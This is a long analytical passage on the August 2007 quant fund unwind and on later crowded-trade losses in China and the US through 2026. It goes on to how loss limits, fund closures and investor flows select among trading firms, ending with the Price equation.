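Khandani and Lo thought something besides selling had changed on Wednesday the 8th. Market makers stand ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, which normally limits price swings. To approximate their profits, Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy that bought the tenth of stocks that had fallen most in the last five minutes, shorted the tenth that had risen most, and held both positions for five minutes. On August 3 it made an average of 4.28 basis points (hundredths of a percent) each time. It lost a little over 1 basis point on Monday and Tuesday, then 18.69 on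 Wednesday and 9.82 on Thursday.

Khandani and Lo inferred that some market makers withdrew their money on Wednesday after seeing how much selling there was. The exchanges' official dealers had to keep trading, but hedge funds that had taken over much of this work could stop at any time. With fewer market makers, the same sale would move prices further. As evidence, Khandani and Lo point out that trading related to four of the five factors was no heavier on Wednesday and Thursday than earlier in the week, although losses were far larger.

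This inference is weaker than the evidence that funds were closing similar portfolios. The simulated market maker loses money whenever prices keep moving in the same direction, which heavier selling could cause even if no market maker had left. Khandani and Lo also cite a jump in their estimate of price impact, but the jump came on Friday the 10th, two days after the supposed withdrawal began.

Trading had become more expensive even before August. By July 26 the price-impact estimate was 1.5 times its level on July 2. Khandani and Lo calculate that a $5,000 stock order then moved the price as much as an order for about $353,000 had at the start of the month. The $353,000 figure assumes that impact grows with the logarithm of order size. If impact grew with the square root of order size instead, the same increase would mean that a $5,000 order moved the price as much as an $11,250 order had.

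Khandani and Lo warn in both papers that all of this evidence is indirect. They saw no fund's positions or lender's records, and their strategies were much simpler than real ones. They could not identify the first seller. The evidence fits a margin call on a fund with mortgage losses, but it also fits several cautious managers each deciding to borrow less without realizing how crowded their positions were. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but by 2008 they doubted that even those people knew all of it. They kept the two bursts of selling and the warnings when they revised the second paper after peer review.

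### Other accounts

Most other accounts also blame funds that held similar positions and sold at the same time. At the end of the week, The Wall Street Journal's *With Many Holding Same Hands, Quant Funds Find Exiting Costly* attributed the sales to margin calls, higher borrowing costs and voluntary cuts in leverage.

Goldman Sachs (2007) gave a similar explanation in a statement on August 13. It blamed overlapping trades, higher volatility and higher correlations, and said that market prices undervalued the funds' holdings. Its asset management division reached the same view in a report called "The Quant Liquidity Crunch". The division blamed falling leverage and a shortage of buyers, and ruled out news about the companies, according to The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007). Goldman had a reason to call the holdings undervalued, because investors are less likely to leave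 a fund if they think the low prices are temporary. Friday's rebound supports at least part of the claim. According to Khandani and Lo, the division also found signs of similar selling in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe, so the cause was probably not limited to American stocks.

On August 9, before the rebound, Matthew Rothman, an analyst at Lehman Brothers, blamed a rush to reduce leverage for the losses. In a later report, which Khandani and Lo quote, he wrote that risk models had failed because quants had become "our own asset class, creating our own contagion". A model based on past prices could estimate how often cheap stocks had fallen, but not what would happen if most of their owners sold at once, because the data included no such event.

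Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the bell curve that simple risk models assume, even one such day would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. Khandani and Lo conclude that either extreme returns are far more common than the bell curve implies, or the standard deviation changes over time and occasionally jumps. The simple reversal rule's worst day was a loss of only about 5.5 standard deviations, based on its 2006 returns, though Goldman's funds held different positions.

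In a September letter to investors, which Alex Masterley (2007) reposted, Global Alpha's managers admitted that quantitative strategies contained more money than "we and many others appreciated". They said they had always kept track of their main competitors, but many others were using related strategies. Stein's theory of crowding requires this kind of ignorance about how many others are using a strategy.

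Pedersen (2009), in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, compares the crisis to a rush out of a crowded theater. The comparison suggests that even a fund with no losses and patient lenders might sell because it expects other funds to sell first. Khandani and Lo mention the more aggressive possibility of predatory trading, in which a trader who knows that a rival must sell does so first and buys back later at a lower price. It would be hard to tell either kind of sale from a forced one using prices alone.

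Ten years later, MSCI's *Fast-moving Markets* stated as fact, without naming the funds, that multi-strategy funds had sold stocks to meet collateral requirements. It also suggested that quants might have noticed the trouble sooner if they could have seen factor returns during the day. Khandani and Lo's five-minute data partly support this, since the value portfolios were falling by August 2. But a manager who noticed would still have had to decide whether to sell.

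### Selling or holding on

A fund normally cuts its positions after a large loss so that it can survive another one. In the earlier example, the fund at 8 to 1 has $74.6 million of capital by Thursday night and still has $800 million of positions, so its leverage has risen to 10.7 to 1. To return to 8 to 1, it must close about $203 million of positions. One fund could probably do that without much effect on prices. If fifty similar funds did it at once, they would close about $10 billion of positions, and the resulting price changes would lower everyone's capital again.

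Khandani and Lo call the funds' decision to cut risk "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". A fund that kept its positions would still have suffered from the other funds' sales. It would have taken larger losses on Thursday and might have had to close on worse terms.

The effect of selling depended heavily on which day the fund sold. The table below applies the simulated returns to the fund that began the week with $100 million. It leaves out the cost of closing the positions, which would have been high.

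| The fund's decision | Capital on Friday night |
|---|---|
| Kept the same amount invested all week | $98.3 million |
| Closed everything on Tuesday night | $97.4 million |
| Halved its positions on Wednesday night | $92.2 million |
| Closed everything on Wednesday night | $86.0 million |
| Closed everything on Thursday night | $74.6 million |

A fund that sold on Tuesday did almost as well as one that held on all week. The worst result came from holding on for three days and then selling just before the rebound, which a lender could force a fund to do. A fund that held on had lost 14 percent of its capital by Wednesday night and 25 percent by Thursday night. If its lender withdrew credit after a 20 percent loss, the fund would have lost its credit just before Friday's rebound.

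Khandani and Lo note that this danger is greater for stocks than for investments that funds value only once a month. A one-day fall of 20 percent can trigger a margin call on a stock portfolio but may never appear in a monthly valuation. They also think constantly updated prices sped up the rebound, because other investors could see what was happening and step in.

Traders who could keep their positions did well. In the second paper's simulation, a reversal portfolio formed at the end of Wednesday, August 8, lost 3.99 percent the next day but was up 8.20 percent after five trading days. With 8 to 1 leverage, a trader would have lost about 16 percent of their capital at first but finished up about 33 percent.

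Nobody knew on Thursday night that prices would recover the next day, so the recovery does not show that all the funds should have held on. If Friday had been as bad as Thursday, the fund in the table would have had $63.2 million left and leverage of almost 13 to 1. A manager who held on successfully may have had better judgement than one who sold, or may only have had more patient lenders.

Some funds could also get new money. Goldman's Global Equity Opportunities fund received a rescue of up to $3 billion, according to Next Finance's *Quant funds in turmoil*. A fund with the same losses but no large bank behind it would have had fewer choices.

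Investors could also withdraw money, though they usually gave more notice than lenders did. In August, Global Alpha's investors gave notice that they would withdraw $1.6 billion, almost a fifth of its assets. By November 14 the fund had lost 37 percent for the year. Investors expected losses and withdrawals to shrink it by about $6 billion, or 60 percent, in 2007, according to a Bloomberg report in Naked Capitalism's *Goldman's Global Alpha Assets May Fall* (2007). The managers had predicted in their September letter that fewer and smaller competitors would remain, but their own fund was also shrinking. They may still have been right that less competition would benefit their investors.

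Two funds with the same signal could therefore end the month very differently because of how they had borrowed. The difference was only partly luck, since leverage is part of a strategy and each fund had chosen its own. But a fund could not easily have been cautious in advance. Khandani and Lo describe an "arms race" in which funds kept raising leverage because investors rewarded high returns. A fund using the reversal rule at 4 to 1 would have lost half as much in those three days as one at 8 to 1, but it would also have earned half as much on an average day in 2006, and its investors might have left before the crisis.

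## Whether firms adapted: unwinds after 2007

Unwinds have not been especially rare since August 2007. Chinese quants lost heavily together in early 2024 and again in July 2026, and American and global funds had at least five shared losses between June 2025 and November 2026. After August 2007, every quant had reason to know that its rivals might own the same stocks and sell them on the same day, and some of the funds that had lost most were shrinking or closing. If the survivors learned from this, or if the most fragile firms disappeared, later unwinds should have been rarer or milder.

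### What firms changed

Ten years after the crisis, Gary Chropuvka, who helped lead Goldman Sachs's quantitative unit, said the unit had rebuilt the business "based on the lessons we learned", according to Financial Advisor. Validea's *Goldman's Rebuilt Quant Approach* describes a unit that used borrowed money in only some of its funds, spread its bets more widely and watched for crowded trades. But by then almost every asset manager was betting on similar factors.

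Watching for crowded trades mainly helps the firms that exit first. According to the Risk.net article *Robert Litterman*, named after a former Goldman manager, many quants knew by July 2007 that too many investors had made similar bets, and these quants began shrinking their stock portfolios that month to manage the risk. Khandani and Lo found signs of such selling in that month's trades. This selling may have helped start the unwind.

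Firms also looked for signals that their rivals didn't have. In *The quant renaissance*, Xiang and Ben-Akiva (2026) report that the number of models using alternative data (information from outside company accounts) nearly tripled. They also describe machine learning and methods that adjust the weight of each factor as conditions change. Xiang and Ben-Akiva work for Man Group, which sells quantitative funds, and they offer little evidence that these methods have made firms' returns less alike.

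Some of their evidence even suggests the opposite. Economic conditions such as interest rates and inflation normally account for 15 to 25 percent of the variation in factor returns, but accounted for more than 40 percent at peaks around 2009 and in 2018–2019. They account for still more of the variation in actual managers' returns. If managers had found many independent sources of profit, that share should be lower for them than for the textbook factors.

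Xiang and Ben-Akiva think shared risk controls are partly responsible. A rule that makes each fund safer can also make the funds' trades more alike. Suppose two funds hold mostly different stocks, and each aims for a yearly volatility of 10 percent. If both portfolios' volatility rises to 15 percent, both funds must cut their positions by a third to return to the target. They will sell at about the same time, and their sales will add up in any stock they both own.

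### China in 2024 and 2026

Many Chinese quants sell funds that they promise will beat a stock index. Before 2024 they did this partly by owning shares in companies smaller than those in the index. Others ran market-neutral funds that bought small stocks and shorted index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell an index at a set price on a later date. Some of these funds had leverage of up to 300 percent, according to Bloomberg's *‘Markets are brutal’* (2024).

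In January 2024 small stocks began to fall, and funds sold some of them as investors withdrew money. The fall caused losses on "snowballs", derivatives tied to stock indexes, and brokers responded by selling index futures. This selling lowered futures prices relative to the index, which made hedging more expensive. For example, if an index stands at 5,000 and its future at 4,800, a fund that shorts the future loses the 200-point gap by expiry, when the two prices meet. Market-neutral funds closed positions to avoid this cost, which meant selling more small stocks.

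State-backed funds then bought large stocks to support the market. A quant that owned small stocks and was short an index lost on both positions. In the two weeks to February 8, the leading quants trailed the CSI 500 index by an average of 12 percentage points. Bloomberg's *Man Group Says China Stock Rout Mirrors 2007 US Quant Meltdown* reports that Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at Man Group, blamed crowding and leverage and compared the episode to August 2007. Li Minghong, who invests in hedge funds for a Beijing firm, told Bloomberg that such risks had been foreseeable but had arrived sooner than expected, which suggests that knowing about the danger had not been enough to avoid it.

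Quants that had bet on large companies came through the turmoil well, according to Advisor Perspectives (2024). Regulators then capped leverage and restricted trading at the start and end of the day, so some of the later caution was compulsory. China's securities regulator also promised to control the size and leverage of the swaps behind the market-neutral funds (Yue, 2024).

Closures changed the industry much less. The number of Chinese quants managing more than 10 billion yuan fell only from 32 to 30 in the first half of 2024 (The Express Tribune, 2024), and a firm could leave that group by shrinking rather than closing. The industry's assets under management grew from about 1.6 trillion yuan in autumn 2024 (Hedgeweek) to 2.6 trillion by August 2026 (The Straits Times, *China’s quant funds snap back in sign of resilience after rout*).

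In July 2026, stocks linked to artificial intelligence fell sharply. A fund run by High-Flyer, one of China's best-known quant firms, lost 15.7 percent in a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026). Its benchmark index fell by more than 12 percent, so the fund trailed it by less than 4 percentage points. That shortfall was smaller than the 12 points of 2024, although it covers one fund for one week.

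The shared bet had also changed, so avoiding the crowded trade of 2024 had not kept these firms out of another in 2026. In *量化私募年内收益大幅回吐，多只产品上周跌超15%*, 李 (2026) explains that the smallest companies did worst in 2024 because their shares were hard to sell, while in 2026 the losses came from technology stocks and other recent winners. HanTak, another quant firm, told investors that factors which usually offset one another had all fallen together.

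Borrowing still made a large difference. The Jupiter Tactical Trading Fund in Hong Kong, a market-neutral fund with leverage of two to four, lost about 43 percent between the start of July and July 24, according to cash.ch's *Asiatischer Hedgefonds bricht wegen KI-Problematik um mehr als 40 Prozent ein*. A market-neutral strategy at its mainland affiliate, Minghong, was still up 4 percent for the year, and mainland funds of this kind typically don't borrow. But leverage cannot be the only difference, because even at four to one, a 43 percent loss means Jupiter's positions lost about 11 percent of their value. It probably owned different stocks as well.

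Quant funds appear to have been net buyers during the July fall, according to Wu (2026) in *Quant funds blamed for China’s market decline. Data suggests they softened fall*, although some investors accused them of speeding it up by dumping shares. One firm, Mingshi, said its model had bought more technology stocks during the panic, and its strategy gained 16.6 percent in the first week of August. A fund that hasn't borrowed can keep its shares through a fall like this as long as its investors don't withdraw their money. Chinese funds that track and try to beat an index returned 9.1 percent on average that week, 2.9 percentage points more than the indexes.

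### Slower losses in 2025 and early 2026

Between June 1 and July 25, 2025, quants trading American stocks lost money steadily while the market rose about 8 percent. Goldman's prime brokerage, the part of the bank that lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, estimated the loss at 4.2 percent, or about 0.11 percent per trading day. Stock-pickers did not have similar losses.

MSCI looked for the cause with a factor model, which divides each stock's return into the parts that its traits explain and a part that they don't:

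$$r_i=\sum_k x_{ik}f_k+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is how strongly stock *i* has trait *k*, $f_k$ is the return on that trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder. That summer, volatile and heavily shorted stocks did well, while profitable companies and recent winners did badly, which was bad for a fund that buys strong companies and shorts weak ones. Several factors moved by about twice or more the volatility the model had forecast.

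MSCI also found a pattern in the returns that the model's factors did not explain. Suppose the model adds 2 percentage points to a stock's expected return because many investors have shorted it, and 3 because it is volatile. If the stock rises by 7 percent instead of 5, a fund that is short loses 2 percentage points more than the model predicts. Such errors normally cancel out across a large portfolio. But among the fifth of stocks with the most short selling, the volatile ones kept beating the prediction for weeks, and MSCI saw similar effects for the other traits it examined. About 84 percent of the heavily shorted stocks had at least one of these traits, so spreading short positions across many of them gave a fund little protection.

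MSCI thinks funds were partly closing crowded positions, and cites as evidence a fall in the correlation between stocks that rank highest or lowest on several factors. This evidence is ambiguous because funds that close the same positions together should push the correlation up until they finish. MSCI also had no data on the funds' holdings, and it sells the crowding score it used.

That October, quants lost about 1.8 percent in four trading days while the main American indexes reached record highs, according to Finance News Network. They lost again in January 2026, when a rally in riskier stocks hurt their short positions. Goldman estimated the loss at about 1 percent over ten days, and UBS at about 2.8 percent over two weeks for US-focused funds (Hedgeweek, 2026).

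The losses in late June and early July 2026 had a different trigger. After momentum had done well for nearly three years, recent winners, especially chip makers, fell while cheaper and less volatile stocks rose. Quants, which Goldman calls systematic managers, were up 14.4 percent for the year on June 22 but only 10.8 percent by Goldman's note of July 8, according to CNA (2026). They had lost about 3.1 percent of their June 22 value, while stock-pickers lost 2.2 percent over the same period.

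Lee reports that one five-day stretch was the quants' worst since December 2023. Lee quotes an analyst who blamed part of the selling on value-at-risk limits. Value at risk is an estimate of the most a fund could lose on all but its worst days. It rises with volatility, so a fund already at its limit has to sell when prices become more erratic.

### October and November 2026

In October 2026 technology stocks fell again, and this time nearly every kind of stock hedge fund lost money. Goldman's figures for the month come from Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*, and those for the most publicized day of losses come from Bloomberg's *Hedge funds log widest daily drawdown since Covid in stock rout*. Individual funds' results come from cash.ch (2026) and newmoney's *Hedge funds* (2026).

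| Kind of fund | Average, October | Average, October 22 | Individual funds, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quants | −3.6% | −1.3% | Marshall Wace Tops −3.6%; Quantedge +7.2% |
| Stock-pickers | −3.5% | −1.4% | Marshall Wace Eureka −5.4%; D1 −4.4% |
| Multi-manager funds | No figure | −1.9% | Balyasny −3.4%; Millennium −2.3%; Citadel +1.7% |

D. E. Shaw's Composite fund, which mixes computer-run and human trading, gained 0.7 percent. At Marshall Wace, the strategy that relies on models lost less than the one its managers run. Quants lost about as much as stock-pickers in October, and some did well, so it was not a quant crisis like the one in 2007.

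In 2026, quants seemed to lose money on the same days as other kinds of fund more often than before. From the Covid-19 pandemic to the end of 2025, stock-pickers, quants and multi-manager funds had never all fallen by more than 0.8 percent on the same day, according to Goldman data in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). They did on February 4, July 28 and October 15, 2026, and on October 22 all three lost more than 1 percent.

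Market-neutral stock funds try to cancel out market moves, but PivotalPath's index of these funds fell 2.48 percent in October, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*, while the S&P 500 fell only 0.87 percent. Many funds with different methods probably had similar exposure to stocks linked to AI.

Multi-manager funds had an additional problem because many make their teams start selling after losses of only 5 percent. Hindustan Times reports that managers who had lost money on AI stocks in July promised not to buy so heavily again, but they were caught with large positions a few months later. Walleye, a multi-manager firm, planned to return some capital and cut much of its stock team after its worst month since March 2020, according to CNA's *Tech selloff wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting risk cuts and layoffs* (2026).

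It is harder to say how quants did in November. Zhen and Sen's *Les fonds spéculatifs enregistrent leur pire semaine depuis avril 2025* reports a JPMorgan estimate that hedge funds of all kinds had lost 4 percent for the month by November 20. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* describes heavy selling by computer-run funds, but these are funds that follow price trends or hold less stock when volatility rises, not the market-neutral quants that lost money in 2007. Stocks rebounded in the week to November 26, though hedge funds worldwide were still selling more than they bought, according to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs*.

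### Comparing the later losses with 2007

| Episode | Apparent trigger | Speed | Size of loss | Rebound | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Large stock portfolios closed in a hurry | Three days | 5% to over 30% at named funds | Mostly on the fourth day | Market-neutral quants |
| China, February 2024 | Small stocks fell, then the state bought large ones | Two weeks | 12 points behind the index | Small stocks rose 18% within weeks, but quants were down 8.6% at mid-year | Quants owning small stocks |
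| June–July 2025 | Heavily shorted stocks rose | Eight weeks | 4.2% | Partial, from late July | Quants |
| January 2026 | Riskier stocks rose | Two weeks | 1% or 2.8% | Some relief within days | Quants |
| June–July 2026 | Recent winners fell | About two weeks | 3.1% | None by July 8 | Quants, and stock-pickers less |
| October 2026 | Technology stocks fell | One month | 3.6% | Stocks fell again, then partly recovered in late November | Most kinds of stock fund |

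The American losses look small next to those of 2007, but this is weak evidence that firms adapted, because the 2007 figures come from funds that made headlines and the later ones are mostly averages. The index of market-neutral funds that Khandani and Lo cite lost 0.39 percent in August 2007, including the rebound. PivotalPath's index lost more, 2.48 percent, in October 2026, though the two indexes may cover different funds.

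Quants at least had more time in the later American episodes. On October 22, 2026, they lost 1.3 percent on average, their third-worst day since December 2023. In 2007, the one-day reversal rule lost more than twice as much on each of two consecutive days, even at only 2-to-1 leverage.

Lower leverage cannot explain the whole difference. From Tuesday to Thursday that week in 2007, the rule lost 6.85 percent at 2 to 1 leverage, or about 3.4 percent of the value of its positions. If quants' positions had lost as much in the summer of 2025, a 4.2 percent loss would imply leverage of about 1.2 to 1, well below the 2 to 1 that Khandani and Lo call "unleveraged". Real funds don't all trade the one-day rule, but prices probably moved against them less in 2025 than in 2007. Their holdings may have overlapped less, which would be a sign of adaptation. Or perhaps no large fund had to sell everything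 in three days, which would have been luck.

The other reading is that the same failure keeps recurring because each firm profits from joining a good trade and nobody pays it to keep the market stable. Stein made a similar argument about borrowing. Joining seems to have been profitable, since quants were still up about 11 percent for the year after the October 2025 loss and 10.8 percent after the one in early July 2026. A firm that stayed out of the popular trades might have avoided a 3 percent loss but missed a much larger gain.

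Both readings can be partly right, but there is better evidence that firms have made shared losses less damaging than that they have stopped sharing them. Even the first claim is uncertain, because these funds have not since faced a forced sale in the United States as fast as the one in 2007.

To settle whether firms adapted, researchers would need each fund's daily long and short positions and its borrowing, before and during several unwinds. It would also help to know whether a lender, a risk limit or a manager's own choice caused each sale. If firms have adapted, their portfolios should overlap less than in 2007, or they should sell less after a loss of the same size.

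Bank estimates cannot show whether firms adapted, because each bank sees only its own clients and a large fund may use several banks. Even estimates of the average loss across all hedge funds in October 2026 ranged from 1.2 percent (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds lose 1.2% in October as macro strategies slump, Citco finds*) to 3 percent (JPMorgan).

The leverage figures that banks release can also mislead. Goldman reported that its clients' net leverage fell by 4.2 percentage points to 73.4 percent that month. Net leverage is long positions minus short positions, divided by capital. A market-neutral fund with $400 million on each side and $100 million of capital has net leverage of zero, although its total leverage is 8 to 1.

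## How capital, hiring and closure select among firms

If a bad month closes the most fragile firms, the industry can become sturdier even if no manager has learned anything. The extent of this effect depends on what closes, because parts of a trading firm can grow or disappear separately. A firm can switch off one signal and keep the team that found it, dismiss a team and keep the fund, or close a fund and open another. Its investors and lenders can also force the whole firm to close.

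Switching off a signal takes little effort and leaves the rest of the firm unchanged. Dismissing a team removes it from the firm, but its members can take what they know to a rival. Closing a whole firm shuts down its good teams along with its bad ones.

Closing a firm can cost more than testing and discarding thousands of signals. The multi-manager firm Eisler Capital closed in 2025. Its fund was down only 1.7 percent for the year through August, according to Bloomberg's *Eisler Lost 14.3% Last Year as Hedge Fund Firm Closed Down* (2026), but its assets were shrinking, its staff costs were rising fast and its returns had fallen short of expectations. After deciding to close, it still had to pay the traders who had made money. By December the fund had lost 14.3 percent, nearly all of it through expenses that the firm charged to clients.

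### How long skill takes to show

Whoever decides what to close has to judge largely from returns, which are partly luck. A t-statistic is the number of standard errors by which an average return exceeds zero, and researchers usually ask for at least 2. Since the expected t-statistic after *T* years is the true Sharpe ratio *S* times the square root of *T*, it reaches 2 when

$$T=\left(\frac{2}{S}\right)^2$$

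| True Sharpe ratio | Time for the expected t-statistic to reach 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 months |
| 10 | 10 trading days |

The formula assumes that daily returns are independent, that the Sharpe ratio and volatility stay constant, and that somebody picked the strategy before seeing its results. Real strategies sometimes break each of these assumptions. Alpha decays, and a strategy that makes small steady gains and rare large losses can look excellent for years before the first such loss.

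Even if the assumptions hold, half of the strategies with a given Sharpe ratio will still have a t-statistic below 2 at the time shown in the table. A firm that wants an 80 percent chance of reaching 2 must wait about twice as long.

Investors who pick the best records from a large group will also pick unskilled teams that were lucky. Suppose 1,000 teams trade for four years, and 50 of them have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 while the other 950 have no skill. About 25 of the skilled teams will reach a t-statistic of 2, and so will about 22 of the unskilled ones. If an investor hires all of these teams, only slightly more than half of them will be skilled. After 16 years, 49 of the skilled teams would have reached a t-statistic of 2, but few hedge funds last that long.

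In *Hedge Fund Performance*, Joenväärä, Kauppila and colleagues (2019) merged seven commercial databases to study funds from 1994 to 2016. In the three databases that recorded when funds opened and closed, the average fund lasted between 66 and 77 months. Over about six years, a fund needs a Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.8 for its expected t-statistic to reach 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A fund with a ratio of 0.5 and a typical lifespan would close about ten years before reaching that threshold.

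Outside investors also see weaker evidence than the firm does, because they see returns after fees. Joenväärä and colleagues estimate that the average fund had an alpha of 3 to 4.5 percent a year before fees, but they could not distinguish its alpha after fees from zero.

Selection can therefore be quick and accurate among a high-frequency firm's signals, and close to a lottery among factor funds.

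### Selection inside a multi-manager fund

A multi-manager fund divides capital among its trading teams, much as an outside investor divides it among firms. Many of these funds make a team start selling after a 5 percent loss and may shut it down after a 7.5 percent loss, according to Hindustan Times. The consultancy PivotalPath estimates that the ten largest such firms control $2.2 trillion in gross assets.

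The table uses a simple model to give a rough idea of how well a loss limit separates good teams from bad ones. It shows the chance that a team reaches each loss at some point in its first year. The model treats returns as a random walk with a steady trend, measures losses from the starting capital, and assumes that the team doesn't shrink its positions. The first three teams have a yearly volatility of 5 percent of their capital.

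| Team | Chance of a 5% loss | Chance of a 7.5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 32% | 13% |
| Sharpe ratio of 1 | 9% | 2% |
| Sharpe ratio of 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Sharpe ratio of 1, volatility of 10% | 32% | 17% |

Loss limits do more to protect a fund's capital than to find talent. If half of a fund's teams are unskilled and half have a Sharpe ratio of 1, closing any team that loses 7.5 percent raises the skilled share to 53 percent in a year. A 5 percent limit would raise it to 57 percent, but the fund would dismiss 9 percent of its skilled teams.

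The last row of the table shows that a skilled team that takes twice the risk is as likely to lose 5 percent as a team with no skill. The limit favors small bets as well as good signals, and a team that wants to keep its job may bet less than its signal justifies.

The model also assumes that teams' losses are independent. On November 9, 2026, 32 percent of hedge funds' books were exposed to AI, down from 47 percent in June. When AI stocks fall, teams with very different abilities can reach their loss limits at the same time, and the fund learns mainly that they made the same bet.

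Engineers Gate, a quantitative hedge fund, let go much of one of its teams in November 2026. The team managed a considerable part of the fund's assets and combined computer-run investing with analysis of individual companies. cash.ch reports that Greg Eisner, who runs the firm, told clients that the team's performance after 18 months had not been good enough.

Eighteen months is a short time by the formula. A team needs a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 to have an expected t-statistic of 2 by then, and a team with a true ratio of 1 has an 11 percent chance of having lost money. Eisner may still have been right, because a firm can look beyond 18 monthly returns to its teams' individual trades and check whether their signals predicted anything. He also told clients that multi-manager funds keep rushing out of the same positions in a crisis and that he wanted Engineers Gate to be positioned differently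 at such times, which a team can fail to do even if its average return is respectable.

Engineers Gate had also lost capital that spring. It had managed money for Millennium for more than three years, and Millennium had added another $300 million early in 2026. Engineers Gate then wanted Millennium to accept the same withdrawal limits as its other investors, and the two could not agree, according to Bloomberg's *Millennium and Engineers Gate Wind Down Hedge Fund Partnership* (2026). The fund was down about 7 percent for the year, which may have made Millennium less willing to compromise, but the reported dispute was about how quickly Millennium could withdraw its money. Engineers Gate was already replacing that capital and still expected to start April with about $4 billion.

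After the losses of October 2026, Millennium began withdrawing more than $1.5 billion, including borrowed money, from two other outside funds, Troluce Capital Advisors and Axebrook Capital. According to cash.ch, Millennium did this because of the funds' losses.

After cutting staff, firms hire replacements, often from one another. Walleye's chief executive, Will England, told investors that its stock-picking business had used too many resources for what it earned. Butcher (2026) reports in *Hedge fund has two smiling new equities PMs* that, about two and a half weeks after making cuts to that team, Walleye announced that it had hired stock traders from SIR Capital and Jain Global. These were not quant teams, but a quant firm can hire from rivals in the same way. It then faces the problem of the 1,000 teams again, because a firm that hires people for their past returns will hire some whose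 returns came from luck.

### Launches, closures and investors' money

Counts of entry and exit usually cover hedge funds of every kind and leave out trading firms with no outside investors. HFR, a company that tracks hedge funds, estimated that 561 funds launched and 287 closed in 2025, compared with 406 closures in 2024. HFR's *Hedge Fund Launches, Liquidations Rise to Begin Volatile 2026* (2026) reports 166 launches and 129 closures in the first quarter of 2026. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund launches drop 40% in Q2 as liquidations nearly halve* (2026) reports that both fell in the second quarter, to 100 launches and 70 closures.

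Bianchi and Drew, in *Hedge Funds: Attrition, Biases and the Survivor Premium*, estimate that nearly 9 percent of hedge funds disappeared each year between 1994 and 2001, about twice the rate for mutual funds. European Central Bank figures for 1995 to 2002, which *An Introduction to Hedge Funds* (2009) reproduces, vary widely with fund size. Over seven years, 32 percent of funds with up to $50 million failed (about 5 percent a year), as did 66 percent of those with $50 million to $150 million (about 14 percent a year), but only 3.6 percent of larger ones (about 0.5 percent a year). The figure for large funds doesn't change after the fourth year, probably because there were few old ones to follow.

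A high closure rate doesn't guarantee strong selection, because the funds that close may be much like the ones that stay. *Welcome to the Dark Side*, which covers 1994 to 2001, finds a relatively small difference in performance between surviving and defunct funds. Counting only survivors raises the average return by about 2 percentage points a year, or 4 to 6 points among small, young and leveraged funds. Small size and poor performance both made closure more likely. Bianchi and Drew likewise find that chronic poor performance was common among the funds that disappeared. Closure does remove worse funds on average, but part of the 2-point gap must be bad luck that would not have affected the survivors anyway.

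These numbers all come from incomplete data, because funds report to commercial databases voluntarily. Agarwal, Fos and Jiang (2009), in *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings*, compared the databases with the stock holdings that managers must file with regulators, and found that the timing of funds' decisions to start or stop reporting biases the data. Joenväärä and colleagues could sometimes follow a fund in one database after it had left another. In those later months, the funds returned 11 percentage points a year less than the average. A database that is missing those months therefore understates how badly failing funds performed.

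Many good funds are also missing from commercial databases. In *What Do We Know About Institutional-Quality Hedge Funds?*, Brown, Lundblad and Volckmann (2025) found that 178 of 649 managers with at least $1 billion in hedge funds were in no commercial database. Funds that appeared only in PivotalPath's private data had an alpha of 6.9 percent a year, compared with 2.6 percent for funds that appeared only in the commercial databases. PivotalPath provided its data for the study and has a commercial interest in this result. *The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger (and has Performed Better) Than You Think* (2020), a working paper from the U.S. government's Office of Financial Research, similarly found from confidential filings that funds with public data had much lower returns than funds that reported only to regulators, but attracted much more new money.

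That combination could mean that investors select for the worse funds by giving them more money. A more ordinary explanation is that a fund at capacity may refuse new money and has no reason to advertise, so its capital stays the same however good it is. Either way, growth in a fund's capital is a poor measure of the quality of its strategy.

Investors put a net $45.2 billion into hedge funds in the second quarter of 2026, according to HFR figures in DAS INVESTMENT's *Hedgefondsbranche wächst so stark wie nie zuvor* (2026). Firms managing more than $5 billion received $38.1 billion of this, and firms managing less than $1 billion received $0.7 billion. Some of the inflow had little to do with any fund's record. *Capital Inflows Reach Highest Levels Since 2007* (2026) attributes that year's demand mainly to conditions such as geopolitical tension and unpredictable interest rates, which made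 investors want to diversify.

Investment gains added $364 billion in the same quarter, eight times as much as net new money. This comparison understates how much money investors moved, because the net figure leaves out transfers between hedge funds. Still, funds seem to grow in good times mainly by keeping what they earn.

### The Price equation

The Price equation combines growth and copying in one formula. Suppose each dollar of capital either follows a certain trading method or doesn't, and let *z* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Let *w* be the factor by which the dollar grows over a year, and let Δ*z* be the change in the trait when the money passes to its next use. Bars and *E* both mean averages over all the capital at the start. After a year, the average trait is

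$$\bar z_{\text{new}}=\frac{E\big(w(z+\Delta z)\big)}{\bar w}$$

Subtracting the old average, and using the fact that Cov(*w*, *z*) equals *E*(*wz*) minus the product of the two averages, gives

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance measures selection. A trait spreads if the capital carrying it grows faster. The other term measures how well the trait survives copying. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the same result for a population with any number of types.

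Suppose half the capital carries the trait and grows by 10 percent, while the rest does not grow. The average growth factor is 1.05, and the covariance between the trait and the growth factor is 0.55 − 0.525 = 0.025. If nothing is lost in copying, the trait's share of capital rises by 0.025/1.05, from 50 percent to 52.4 percent.

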